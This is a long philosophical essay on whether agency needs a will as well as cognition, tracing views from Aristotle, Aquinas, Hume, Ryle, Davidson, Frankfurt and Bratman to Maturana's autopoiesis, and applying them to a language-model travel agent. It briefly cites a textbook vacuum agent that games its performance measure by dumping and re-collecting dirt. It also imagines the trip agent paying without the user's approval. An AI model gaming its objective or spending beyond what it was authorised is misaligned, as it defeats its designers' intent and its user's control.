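# Does agency in artificial systems need a will as well as cognition?

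## What is being asked: cognition, volition and agency

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely be moved or produce an output. A person crossing the road has this capacity, unlike a stone rolling downhill, but philosophers, biologists and computer scientists disagree about the cases in between. One old view is that an agent needs both cognition, which takes in and processes information, and a will, which pushes towards one outcome and away from others. Computer programs that search, plan and spend money have revived interest in the question, because their cognition is easy to observe but their will, if they have one, is not.

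Suppose a traveller asks a language-model agent (a large language model running in a loop with tools, memory and a task) to get her to New York by Thursday evening for under $400. The agent searches the airlines, rules out flights that land too late, compares the rest, picks one at $310 and pays for it without asking her to approve the booking. Most of this is already possible. On 12 November 2026, four companies, including the booking platform Travelport and the card network Mastercard, announced that an AI travel agent had searched for, booked, paid for and ticketed a real airline seat in a trial (FinWave Japan, *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了*, 2026). In that trial, the customer approved the exact booking and price before any money moved. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) describes a product that books trips, concert tickets and restaurants.

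Everything the agent did in that story was information processing. It read fares, ranked them and sent a message that triggered a payment. What else would have to be true of the agent for the purchase to count as its own decision, as it would if a human assistant had bought the ticket?

Cognition is taking in, storing and using information, as in perceiving, representing, predicting and reasoning. Some biologists extend the term to whatever a living thing does to stay alive, which changes the question considerably. Agency is harder to define because, in a very loose sense, almost everything has it. Acid, for example, acts on metal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, philosophers usually use the term to mean the performance of intentional actions, though some dispute that the two are the same.

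### Five senses of volition

Volition is the general term for the will, and writers have used it to mean at least five different things. The trip agent fits some of these meanings better than others.

The plainest sense of will is wanting, or conation, which is a state that pushes towards an outcome, such as a desire, a drive or a preference. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a typical language agent as a language model surrounded by files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences, with a program that determines what the model does with each. One such agent, a character in a simulated town called Smallville, started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. On one popular theory, to desire something is to be disposed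 to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. By that theory, the character desired a party and the trip agent wants a ticket. On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have come about, so a system that feels nothing has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini side against the hedonic theory, partly because they can conceive of someone who acts from duty and takes no pleasure in it.

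Choosing a ticket, unlike just wanting one, means settling on one option and so forming an intention. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention to AI. On this account, an intention is a commitment that limits later deliberation, while a desire only marks out a state the agent might prefer. Someone who intends to take the 9.40 flight stops comparing flights and starts thinking about how to get to the airport. If the trip agent finds a fare ten dollars lower on its next pass through the loop and reruns the whole comparison, it had only ranked the flights, without committing to one. If it keeps to the 9.40 unless something serious changes, it at least behaves as if it had an intention.

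The word "commit" can mislead here. *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nambi Palanivelu of the consultancy Cognizant, in a video series the company presents, accepted that AI can reason and recommend but said that "the system of record has to commit". That commitment is a confirmed reservation in a booking system, which can exist without anything in the model that resists reconsideration.

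Executing a choice means starting an action and keeping it up against effort, delay or distraction. People often fail at this even when their wants and choices are sound, as when someone decides to renew a passport and lets four months go by. For the trip agent, the obstacles are a payment page that times out or a flight that the airline reroutes after the purchase. Travelport's chief technology officer, Andrew Jordan, told Mills that such disruptions are the hardest part of servicing trips with AI. A loop that retries until the ticket arrives does persist, in a sense. But nothing obviously tempts it to stop, and it is unclear whether persistence without temptation is what people have meant by willpower.

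The trip agent looks weak on self-determination, which means acting for ends that are the system's own and not merely assigned to it, because the traveller chose to go to New York. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that humans mostly specify the goals of present AI agents, which are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. In their example, which resembles the trip, an agent given the task of buying a cinema ticket might, without explicit prompting, check the schedules and reviews, consider the user's tastes and make the purchase. The payment industry makes a similar distinction. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Fourez (2026) introduced in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, is a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorised, so the "intent" is the cardholder's and not the agent's.

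Still, being assigned an end does not by itself disqualify an agent. A human assistant who books the same trip is also given the destination by someone else, and she is clearly acting. But she has other ends, such as earning a wage or getting home by six, which explain why she took this one on. It is much less clear whether the trip agent has any other ends that explain why it follows its instruction.

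Reflective will, the most demanding of the five, means endorsing or rejecting one's own wants. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that this sets persons apart from other agents, because only persons form desires about which of their desires should move them. A traveller may want the cheapest fare and also wish that price influenced her less. The trip agent would need to do something similar, such as recognising that its instructions favour airlines that pay commission and refusing to act on that bias. A language model can easily write that it refuses, but the refusal would also have to change which flight it buys. Even that change might show only that one instruction had outweighed another. Frankfurt was distinguishing persons from other agents, though, so a system could lack reflective will completely and still act.

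### Belief, desire and the standard theory of action

The account of action that most philosophers start from requires much less than all five. This standard theory grew out of Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s. It holds that an event is an intentional action when it is caused in the right way by mental states that make sense of it from the agent's point of view. The simplest version has two such states, a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. The traveller wants to be in New York and believes that pressing "buy" will get her there. The desire and the belief together cause the press, so the press is an action. If she bought the last seat, she also shut out another passenger without meaning to. On the usual view, shutting out the passenger is also something she did, because the same event was intentional under the description "buying a ticket".

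The phrase "in the right way" matters because a person's mental states can cause a movement that matches their intention without the person acting. Davidson imagined a climber who intends to rid himself of the weight and danger of the man on his rope by loosening his grip. The intention unnerves him so much that his hand loosens involuntarily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such deviant causal chains as the most serious and persistent problem for the theory. Something similar could happen in software. An instruction to book a flight might crash a script, and the crash might happen to submit the right order. The correct output would not be evidence that the program had acted.

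Many philosophers now add intentions as a separate ingredient, agreeing with Bratman that no combination of desires and beliefs can play the role intentions play in long-term planning. The standard theory therefore allows for wanting and choosing, but not for a further act of will that nothing causes. A minority of philosophers, the volitionists, take such an act to be the source of all action.

Beliefs and desires are usually distinguished by their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, while desires aim to make the world match them. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) quotes Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up with exactly the same words. But if the shopper's list doesn't match his purchases, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's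 list doesn't match them, the mistake is in the list.

In 1994, Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a difference in function. When someone has a perception that *p* is false, a belief that *p* tends to disappear, whereas a desire that *p* tends to endure and to dispose the person to make *p* true. The same test can be applied to each line of the trip agent's memory. One line gives the fare as $310. When the airline's page shows $355, the agent overwrites it. Another line has the traveller in New York on Thursday. When the agent finds that no ticket exists yet, it leaves the line alone and keeps searching. By Smith's test, the first line is a belief and the second is a desire.

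Sobel and Copp think the test fails as an account of what beliefs and desires are. An experienced driver who sees an apparent puddle on a hot road still believes the road is dry, so a belief can survive a contrary appearance. If the test uses a belief that *p* is false instead of an appearance, it becomes circular, because it explains belief in terms of belief. Desires can fail the test too, as when a fair-weather fan stops wanting her team to win once it starts losing. These are good objections to the test as a definition, but they are weaker against its use as a rough way to sort the states of a system that engineers can inspect. Even there, a similar problem arises when an agent sees $355, judges the page out of date and keeps its earlier figure of $310.

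### What computer scientists mean by an agent

AI textbooks define agents without most of this. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon it through actuators. A software agent perceives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files or sending packets. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function *f*: *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of possible histories of percepts and *A* the set of actions. For a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, the whole function can be to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other one. Roli counts thermostats as agents in *Intelligent agents*, a set of slides from the book.

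A rational agent, on this scheme, selects for each history the action it can expect to score highest on a performance measure. That measure fills the role that wanting would have, and it typically comes from the designer. Russell and Norvig warn designers to choose it carefully, because a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it collects can do best by dumping the dirt out and collecting it again. Their definition of "autonomy" doesn't require a will either. An agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. A vacuum cleaner that learns where dirt tends to appear therefore gains autonomy, even though its designer chose the goal of cleaning.

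The trip agent easily meets the textbook definition of an agent. So does a pocket calculator, if we view it as choosing to display "4", though Russell and Norvig concede that this view would hardly help anyone understand calculators. They offer the definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as an absolute division of the world into agents and non-agents.

Richer definitions of agency tend to reintroduce volitional terms. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes a hierarchy from thermostats, through reflex systems with a simple internal model, to a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that arrives in time. The paper focuses on human agency, which it describes as modelling the world, comparing the consequences of actions and selecting the option that best advances one's goals. Modelling and comparing are cognition, but selecting looks like choosing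 and having goals looks like wanting, unless someone can show that these are cognition too.

### Three positions and two claims

One position is that cognition suffices for agency. A system that models its surroundings well enough to act flexibly in them is an agent, and nothing else is required. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) leans towards this view. On its account, the more a system adjusts its behaviour in the way that something with beliefs and goals would, the more it counts as an agent. It also argues that robust adaptation suggests a system has a rich causal model, which makes it more plausible that the system really has beliefs and goals.

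A rival position is that cognition and volition are distinct and agency needs both. Most people who accept the standard theory of action interpret the theory this way. This position does not automatically rule out agency in machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for beliefs and desires separately, and conclude that almost all the theories they survey allow language agents to have both.

Others hold that agency needs neither in the usual sense. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues argued in 2009 that bacteria are agents because they regulate their own exchanges with their surroundings and keep their metabolism going, without any mental representation of a goal. On that account, existing artificial systems lack even minimal agency. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) also does without mental representations, but for the practical purpose of assessing how artificial agents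 function even where human design guides what they do. Whether machines count as agents under a definition that leaves out the mind therefore depends on what the definition requires instead.

Much of the dispute between these camps conflates two claims: that agency needs volition, and that volition is something over and above cognition. Either can be true without the other. Someone might accept that nothing acts without wanting, but hold that wanting is itself a kind of belief or prediction. A machine with the right cognition would then also have wants, so cognition would suffice for agency even though agency needs volition. Or someone might hold that desires are a distinct kind of state, but deny that every action needs one. For example, a person's belief that she ought to visit a sick uncle might move her to go without any separate desire.

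That last thought contradicts the Humean theory of motivation, on which motivation always requires desire. *Direction of Fit* traces an attempt to base Hume's claim on the difference between belief and desire. But philosophers often use "desire" for any motivating state, as PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* points out. In that broad sense, "action requires desire" is close to a truism and cannot show whether a machine lacks something.

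The second claim is hard to judge for the trip agent, even with all the parts in view. The agent's fares and goal are both stored in memory as English sentences, and the same model reads both. They differ only in how the program uses them. People who think believing and wanting differ only in use should grant that the agent has a volitional state, while those who expect wanting to involve a feeling, or a body with needs, will not.

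Whether an artificial system can be morally responsible may depend on the answer. Many people think moral responsibility requires free will, and *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) makes intentional agency a condition of free will. On this view, if the trip agent buys the wrong ticket, it can share the blame only if it can make decisions. Moral status may also depend on the answer, since on some theories a being's life goes well when it gets what it wants. But AI welfare researchers distinguish agency from consciousness and sentience, as *Before the Choice* (2026) notes, and a system could turn out to have agency without the other two.

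## The will as a separate power, and attempts to do without it: Aristotle to the 1980s

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle explained human action using only thought and desire, without a separate faculty of will. Medieval philosophers thought this left something out, so they treated the will as a power of its own. From the seventeenth century onwards, others tried to remove it again. Several of the arguments that seem to attack the will as a whole concern only one of the five meanings of "will".

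In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle counts an act as voluntary, roughly, when the source of the movement is in the agent and the agent knows the particular circumstances. A man carried off by the wind isn't acting voluntarily. A sailor who throws cargo overboard in a storm is harder to classify, because nobody would do that for its own sake, but Aristotle thinks the act is more voluntary than not. Animals and small children also act voluntarily on this account.

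They don't choose, however. Aristotle defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", and he reaches this definition mostly by elimination. Choice can't be appetite, because people with self-control choose against their appetites. It can't be wishing, because someone can wish to be immortal, or wish for a particular athlete to win, but can only choose what she thinks her own efforts could bring about. It isn't a kind of opinion either, because opinions are true or false while choices are good or bad, and some people have fairly good opinions about what to do and still choose badly. That leaves desire that results from deliberation. A doctor, for example, wants her patient to be well, reasons backwards from that end to a step she could take now, and so comes to want to take that step.

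Aristotle also says that intellect moves nothing by itself and that only thinking aimed at some end does. If that is right, action requires wanting, and choosing is wanting guided by thought. He doesn't really prove the point. He compares affirming and denying in thought with pursuing and avoiding in desire, but someone who believes that the judgment "I ought to do this" already motivates a person to do it could reject the comparison. His account is less demanding about self-determination, since an agent can choose even when its end is fixed. The doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, just as the trip agent doesn't deliberate about whether to go to New York.

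### Can the will refuse what the intellect judges best?

Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, treated the will as a distinct power that depends on the intellect. He called it a rational appetite, meaning a capacity to want things because the intellect presents them as good. A sheep runs from a wolf by instinct, whereas a person can compare running with hiding. Aquinas thought that people necessarily want happiness but need not want any particular thing in this life, because none is good in every respect. Whether someone wants to take a journey, for example, depends on whether she thinks of it as an adventure or as an expense.

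The will can also direct the intellect, as when someone decides to stop thinking about the expense. Aquinas noticed that this might lead to an infinite regress, since each act of will needs a prior thought, and that thought might need a prior act of will. He ended the regress at the intellect, because some thoughts need no prior act of will. Historians use "intellectualism" for views that give the intellect this priority.

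Intellectualism seems to leave no room for choosing differently. If the evidence fixes what a person judges best, and her judgment fixes what she wills, then a sinner has only made a mistake in reasoning. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned 219 propositions, including versions of the claim that the will necessarily follows reason's judgment. Around 1300, John Duns Scotus defended the opposite view, voluntarism. He argued that the intellect has to assent to what it clearly sees to be true, but the will can always hold back. Even someone who saw perfect happiness in front of her could refrain from willing it, although she could not hate it.

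Scotus's view makes some choices hard to explain. A traveller might judge the early flight better in every way and then book the late one. Her judgment can't explain the booking, and Scotus accepted that the explanation may end with the will. To his critics that sounds like chance, and the same worry arises when two options are exactly equal. An intellectualist can reply that something about the late flight must have seemed better to her when she booked. The case alone can't settle the dispute, because each side describes her thinking differently.

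Both men assumed that people want things. They disagreed about whether a person's judgment of what is best determines her choice. Scotus's case is strongest if people sometimes choose what they know to be worse. But even that would not establish a special power of refusal, because a strong desire for another hour in bed might explain the choice of the late flight just as well.

### Hobbes, Hume and the three parts of the mind

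Thomas Hobbes thought it was a mistake to treat the will as a power. In *Leviathan* (1651), he described deliberation as a series of appetites and aversions that continues until the person acts or gives up. He called the last of these the will, so any animal that deliberates has a will, whether or not it reasons. Hobbes rejected the medieval definition of the will as "rational appetite" because it would mean that nobody could voluntarily act against reason. He also had less trouble than Aristotle with the case of a man who throws his goods into the sea during a storm to save the ship. Hobbes held that the man does so very willingly.

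Hobbes's account of the will as the last appetite before action works better for immediate acts than for plans. On Monday, a traveller decides to fly on Thursday, cancels her Thursday meetings and asks a neighbour to feed the cat. Her last appetite before boarding won't occur for three days, so Hobbes would call what she has on Monday an inclination. But she treats the matter as closed, which people don't usually do when they only have an inclination, so his account of wanting leaves out much of what choosing involves.

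David Hume went further in separating thought from motivation. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that there are two kinds of reasoning, one about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and one about causes and effects, and that neither can motivate anyone alone. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes, and without some such desire the total wouldn't move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't motivate someone who cares about neither. Hume added that a passion doesn't represent the world, so it can't be false and reason can't contradict it.

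An obvious objection to Hume's view is that people often do what they think they should without feeling any passion. Hume replied that some passions are so calm that people mistake them for reason. This is plausible for feelings such as a steady concern for one's children, but it stretches "passion" towards the broad sense of "desire" that makes his claim nearly a truism. Still, given his argument, anyone who thinks a system could act on information alone has to explain why it would do one thing with the information and not another.

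The will nevertheless survived as a category of psychology. Older writers had usually divided the mind into knowing and desiring. In eighteenth-century Germany, Moses Mendelssohn and Johann Nicolaus Tetens helped to make feeling a separate category, and Immanuel Kant adopted a threefold division into cognition, feeling and desire. One argument for the extra category was that a person can take great pleasure in a beautiful painting without wanting to buy it, touch it or do anything else about it. If so, feeling and wanting are different, and a system's lack of feeling wouldn't by itself show that it wants nothing.

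But sorting mental states into three kinds doesn't show that the mind has three separate parts. John Locke had already mocked this way of thinking in 1690. He thought people who say that the will chooses might as well say that the singing faculty sings. The person chooses and sings, and "the will" is a name for her ability to choose.

### Ryle's regress

The best-known attack on the will is *The Concept of Mind* (1949), by the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. *The Concept of Mind* rejects the threefold division, but its main target is the volition, a mental act that supposedly turns a wish into a muscle movement. Ryle points out that nobody describes a morning as containing five quick and easy volitions and two difficult ones. A boy on a high diving board couldn't say when he willed the dive. Was it when he set foot on the ladder, or when he counted to three and didn't go? Courts also decide,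 without evidence of a prior volition, whether a man fired a gun on purpose.

These points show that volitions belong to a theory and not to common sense. That isn't a fatal objection, since Ryle accepts that "ionisation" is also a technical term and a perfectly useful one. His regress argument is more serious:

1. On the theory of volitions, an act is voluntary because a volition caused it.
2. This has to apply to mental acts too, because people can voluntarily concentrate on algebra or try to compose a limerick.
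3. A volition is a mental act, so it must itself be either voluntary or not.
4. If it is not voluntary, the man could not help willing to pull the trigger, and it would be absurd to call his pulling it voluntary.
5. If it is voluntary, then by step 1 an earlier volition caused it, and a still earlier one caused that, without end.

Ryle considers the reply that "voluntary" and "involuntary" don't apply to volitions at all. He answers that "virtuous" and "wicked" presumably wouldn't apply to them either, which would be a problem for moralists who place all praise and blame in the will. This is a good answer to those moralists, but not to someone who wants volitions only to explain how movements start.

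Later defenders of volition, such as Hugh McCann in the 1970s, rejected step 1 instead. A woman opens a door by pushing it, and pushes it by moving her arm. This series has to end in a basic act, something she does without doing anything else first. If a volition is such an act, it is voluntary in its own right, without an earlier volition, and the regress never starts. But if some acts can be voluntary in their own right, moving an arm might be one of them, and the volition would then be unnecessary.

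Volitionists can point to cases where the expected movement doesn't happen. In 1890 William James described a patient who had no feeling in his arm. With his eyes shut, the patient tried to raise his hand while someone held it down, and he was surprised to see afterward that it hadn't moved. He seems to have done something other than raise his hand. Volitionists say it was the same inner act that comes before successful movements. A critic can accept that he tried and still doubt that trying is a separate event in ordinary actions such as lifting a cup.

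Hobbes had in effect denied step 4 three centuries earlier. In a dispute with Bishop John Bramhall, he said that he was free to act if he willed, but that it was absurd to speak of willing if he willed. A thirsty man drinks voluntarily, although he didn't decide to be thirsty. On this view, an act is voluntary because it comes from the person's own wants, even if he couldn't help having them. Ryle calls this view absurd but gives little argument against it.

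So the regress shows that adding an inner act can't be a general explanation of what makes acts voluntary, but it doesn't disprove volitions. It applies to one theory of how we carry out acts, not to wanting. Ryle denies that choosing is the same as having a volition. Most voluntary acts don't follow any indecision, and a person can choose to go to the dentist and then not go. He also keeps willpower, as a tendency to stick to tasks despite distraction or discouragement. When a boy ties the wrong knot, Ryle says, we can tell that it was the boy's fault by checking that he knew the right knot and that nothing stopped him from tying it. We don't have to look for a hidden act of will, and on this approach we wouldn't have to look for one in a machine either.

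### Davidson's two ingredients and the problem of weakness of will

Ryle's generation mostly thought that explaining someone's reasons had nothing to do with finding causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Donald Davidson's contemporaries denied even that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gave a cause of the kneeling. Davidson's 1963 paper *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* changed the prevailing view.

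Davidson asked what "because" means in such sentences. Suppose a woman switches on a light. She wants to find her keys, and she would also enjoy annoying the neighbour who complains about the light. Both are reasons for pressing the switch, but she may have pressed it only because she wanted to find her keys. For Davidson, this means that her desire to find them, together with her belief that the light would help, caused her to press the switch, and her desire to annoy the neighbour did not. This causal account became the core of the standard theory. Davidson called such desires "pro attitudes", a broad term that also covers urges and moral views.

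This explanation has no separate will, though wanting remains essential to it. Davidson at first didn't even treat an intention as a further state of mind. To say that James went to church with the intention of pleasing his mother was just another way of describing what he did in terms of his desire and belief. Ryle's regress doesn't arise either, because wanting to find one's keys is a state, not an act.

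The difficulty came from weakness of will, which means freely and intentionally doing one thing while judging that another would be better. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that anyone ever does this. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion in 1952. He argued that judgments about what one ought to do are meant to guide conduct, so a person who doesn't act on such a judgment when she can doesn't sincerely hold it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Hare held that in apparent exceptions, either the person was psychologically unable to do otherwise, or by "I ought" she meant only that other people would say she ought.

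Neither explanation fits J. L. Austin's dinner guest, who takes two portions of an ice-cream dessert divided into one portion per person. He may know perfectly well that he shouldn't, but he doesn't lose control or snatch at the dish. Austin remarks that people often give in to temptation calmly, "and even with finesse". Weakness needn't involve greed, either. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare highlight a toothbrush example that Davidson used to separate what is morally best from what is best overall. A tired man in bed remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, all things considered, it would be better to stay there, but gets up and brushes them anyway.

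In 1970, Davidson set out why such cases are puzzling. He found two principles very plausible:

- If someone wants to do *a* more than *b*, and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do *a* if she intentionally does either.
- If she judges that *a* would be better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more than *b*.

Together these seem to imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Yet Davidson was certain that people do.

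His solution was to distinguish a conditional judgment, such as "given everything I have considered, staying in bed is better", from an unconditional one, such as "staying in bed is better". Similarly, a forecaster can think that rain is likely given the barometer reading without yet concluding that it will rain. The man in bed makes the conditional judgment in favour of staying there but the unconditional judgment in favour of getting up. He is irrational because he ignores the conclusion that his own reasons support. But he doesn't contradict himself, and he acts on his unconditional judgment, so his action is consistent with both principles.

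This may not cover every case. Austin's guest might conclude without qualification that he ought to leave the second portion, and still take it. Davidson's theory makes this hard to explain. By 1978, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Davidson was identifying intentions with unconditional judgments of value, so anyone who intentionally takes the second portion must have judged in its favour. This looks like Socrates' position again, except that it allows for weakness at an earlier step, in reaching the unconditional judgment.

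If the ordinary description of such cases is right, someone can know what is best without being moved to do it. That is evidence that wanting differs from one important kind of cognition. It gives less support to Scotus's independent power of choice, because the guest may just have wanted ice cream more than he wanted to behave well.

### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt built his 1971 account of persons on the fact that someone who gives in to temptation may wish it had less power over him. He used "will" for the desire that actually moves someone to act, which is close to Hobbes's last appetite. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, and a second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

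A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, in order to understand his patients, and still not want the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. Frankfurt then compares three addicts:

| | Wants the drug | Which desire he wants to be moved by |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling addict | Yes, and also wants to refrain | The desire to refrain |
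| Willing addict | Yes | The desire for the drug |
| Wanton | Yes | He has no view |

The unwilling addict takes the drug against his own second-order volition. The willing addict is glad of his addiction and would try to renew it if it faded. The wanton may also have conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one wins. *Frankfurt's Theory* (Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi) quotes the definition, which says that a wanton "does not care about his will". Frankfurt counted animals and very young children as wantons. He thought a wanton could reason well about how to get what it wants, so intelligence alone doesn't make something a person.

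Frankfurt, quoted in notes from Pomona College, holds that people exercise freedom of the will in making their will conform to their second-order volitions. The willing addict has the will he wants, but he would have had it even if he hadn't wanted it. Scanlon explains that the addict therefore acts freely, and is morally responsible for taking the drug, even though he lacks free will.

In 1975, Gary Watson asked why second-order volitions should count as the person's own when they are only more desires. The unwilling addict could also be a wanton about his wish to refrain, not caring whether that wish prevails. If a third-order volition has to settle the matter, a fourth might have to settle that one. Frankfurt had said that a "decisive commitment" ends the series, but Watson replied that this was just refusing to allow the next question. The problem resembles Ryle's regress, but it concerns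 what makes a desire the person's own. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

Frankfurt's later answer compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has checked a sum may stop there, without checking the check, because she is confident of the result. Similarly, a person can identify with a desire wholeheartedly when she finds no remaining conflict about it. This makes stopping less arbitrary, but it also makes reflective will more like an absence of conflict than an act of command.

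Frankfurt (2005) still thought that the ability to step back from one's own mental life, and to approve or disapprove of what one finds there, is probably distinctively human. David Velleman had gone further in 1992, arguing that if a person can disown the desires that move her, a theory that explains action only by such desires leaves the agent out. Alfred Mele replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the agent does take part in such cases, but defectively. Mele seems right on the question of what agency requires. The unwilling addict finds a dealer, pays him and takes the drug, and it would be strange to say that nobody did those things.

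### Bratman on intention

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) starts with decisions about the future, such as a traveller's decision on Monday to fly on Thursday. Neither Davidson's desires and beliefs nor Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires explains such decisions. Humans have limited time to think and need to coordinate with others and with their own future selves, so they settle some matters in advance. They do this by forming intentions, and Bratman argued that neither desires nor beliefs can serve the same purpose.

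The first difference is that intentions need to be consistent with one another. A traveller can reasonably want to spend Thursday in New York and also want to spend it at home, but she can't reasonably intend both if she knows she can't do both. Intentions also guide and limit later deliberation, as with the 9.40 flight, whereas a desire to fly is only something to weigh against other desires.

Bratman tested the difference with an imaginary pair of video games. An ambidextrous player uses one hand for each game and tries to hit a target in both. She knows that the games are linked so that she can't hit both targets, but trying for both gives her a better chance of hitting one. She intentionally hits the first target. If she also intended to hit it, she must have intended to hit the second too, since she treated them alike, and her intentions would have been inconsistent. But her strategy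 is sensible. Bratman concluded that she wanted to hit each target, and let each desire guide one hand, without a settled plan to hit either. So someone can act intentionally towards a goal without the kind of commitment that planning involves.

If Bratman is right, choosing, in the sense of forming a plan, involves more than wanting, but an agent does not need a plan for every goal it pursues. His account also defines intention by its role in reasoning and action, so it requires no immaterial faculty. Programmers soon tried to build such intentions into machines.

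Intention might still be a special kind of belief. Gilbert Harman argued in 1976 that someone who intends to do something believes that she will do it, which would explain why intentions have to be consistent. Bratman's counterexample is an absent-minded cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home. He knows that once he is on his bicycle he tends to go straight home without thinking, so he isn't confident that he will stop. A defender of Harman can say that the cyclist's intention is only to stop if he remembers. But the cyclist might leave space in his bag for a book and tie a ribbon round the handlebars to remind himself, so he is planning to stop even though he doesn't yet believe that he will. The cyclist can also believe that he will do something without intending to do it. He may be quite sure that he will wear down his tyres on the ride, but he makes no plans to ensure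 that he does.

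## Life as a process of cognition: Maturana, Varela and their critics, 1970 to 2009

Philosophers from Aristotle to Bratman mostly assumed that agents have cognition and argued about what else they need. In 1970 the Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana claimed that everything alive has cognition, including plants and bacteria. If he was right, it isn't obvious that a will adds anything to agency.

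Maturana reached this view while working on two questions that seemed unrelated, as he recalled in *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (Maturana and Varela, 1980), his book with his former student Francisco Varela. His medical students kept asking what living things have had in common since life began, and in the laboratory he was studying colour vision in pigeons. He had expected retinal activity to correspond to the light reaching the eye, but many different mixtures of light look the same colour. He and his colleagues had more success comparing the activity with the colours an observer experiences. He concluded that the outside world only triggers activity in a nervous system, and that the system's own structure determines what the activity will be. Perception then seemed to be part of how an organism keeps itself going, which answered both questions.

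### What Maturana meant by cognition

Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, defined a cognitive system as one whose organisation lets it act, within some range of interactions, in ways relevant to its own maintenance, and cognition as the acting itself. Since every organism does this, with or without a nervous system, "living as a process is a process of cognition". By this definition, a leaf cell that captures a photon and starts a step of photosynthesis is cognising. A nervous system extends what an organism can respond to. Light changes the sensors in a cat's eye, for example, but the cat can respond to a bird because its nervous system is sensitive to relations between the activated sensors.

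Maturana considered this cognition and not just chemistry because, he argued, a living thing's organisation implies predictions. Its processes run in a cycle, and each stage needs certain conditions before the next can begin. A cell that makes an enzyme for digesting a sugar in effect predicts that it will meet more of that sugar. The prediction concerns a class of events and not one particular molecule, so Maturana called living things "inferential systems". But nothing in the cell has to represent the prediction. A watermill also works only if the river keeps flowing, and the main difference is that the mill stays intact when the river dries up, while a cell falls apart without the conditions it needs.

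Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, further argued that we judge whether people know something by whether they act effectively in the relevant domain. For an organism, acting effectively means staying alive, so "to live is to cognite".

In Maturana's theory, an organism's knowledge can't be mistaken. He imagined a teacher who asks a student to find the height of a tower using an altimeter. The student ignores the reading, uses the altimeter's length to triangulate the tower's height, and fails the test. Maturana thought the student's behaviour was flawless in itself and was a mistake only relative to the teacher's expectations. This is consistent with his theory, in which an organism either fits its surroundings or disintegrates, but it leaves out the possibility of false belief, which most people think is central to cognition.

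### Autopoiesis

Biologists often define life with a list of features such as growth, metabolism and reproduction. Maturana objected that nobody could tell when such a list was complete without already knowing what life was. Besides, a mule can't reproduce, but it is certainly alive. He and Varela proposed instead that living things are the physical systems that produce themselves, and they called this organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, and these components in turn do two things:

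- Through their interactions, they continually regenerate the network that produced them.
- They make the network a distinct unit in the space where they exist, as a membrane does for a cell.

An autopoietic system, such as a cell, keeps its organisation while constantly replacing its parts. A crystal isn't autopoietic, because it keeps its form by keeping its parts in place. A car isn't either, because a factory makes its parts.

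In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe simulated a very simple case, described in *Patterns of Life* (Varela, 1997). Particles of raw material and a few catalysts move at random on a grid. The catalysts turn raw material into links, which can join into chains and later decay. Raw material can pass through a chain, but catalysts can't. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst, which goes on making links inside it. When part of the loop decays, these links can fill the gap. The boundary therefore helps to maintain the process that repairs it. Nothing in the program reproduces, and Varela argued that reproduction isn't part of the minimal definition of life, because a unit must exist before it can reproduce.

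### A bacterium in a sugar gradient

A bacterium sits in water that contains more sugar on one side than on the other. It takes sugar in through its membrane, breaks it down, and uses the energy and materials to produce more enzymes and more membrane. It maintains the organisation of the whole rather than its particular molecules, few of which will still be there much later.

The bacterium also swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If the sugar concentration has been rising, it tends to swim for longer before tumbling again. Its runs up the concentration gradient are therefore longer than its runs down, so on average it drifts towards the sugar.

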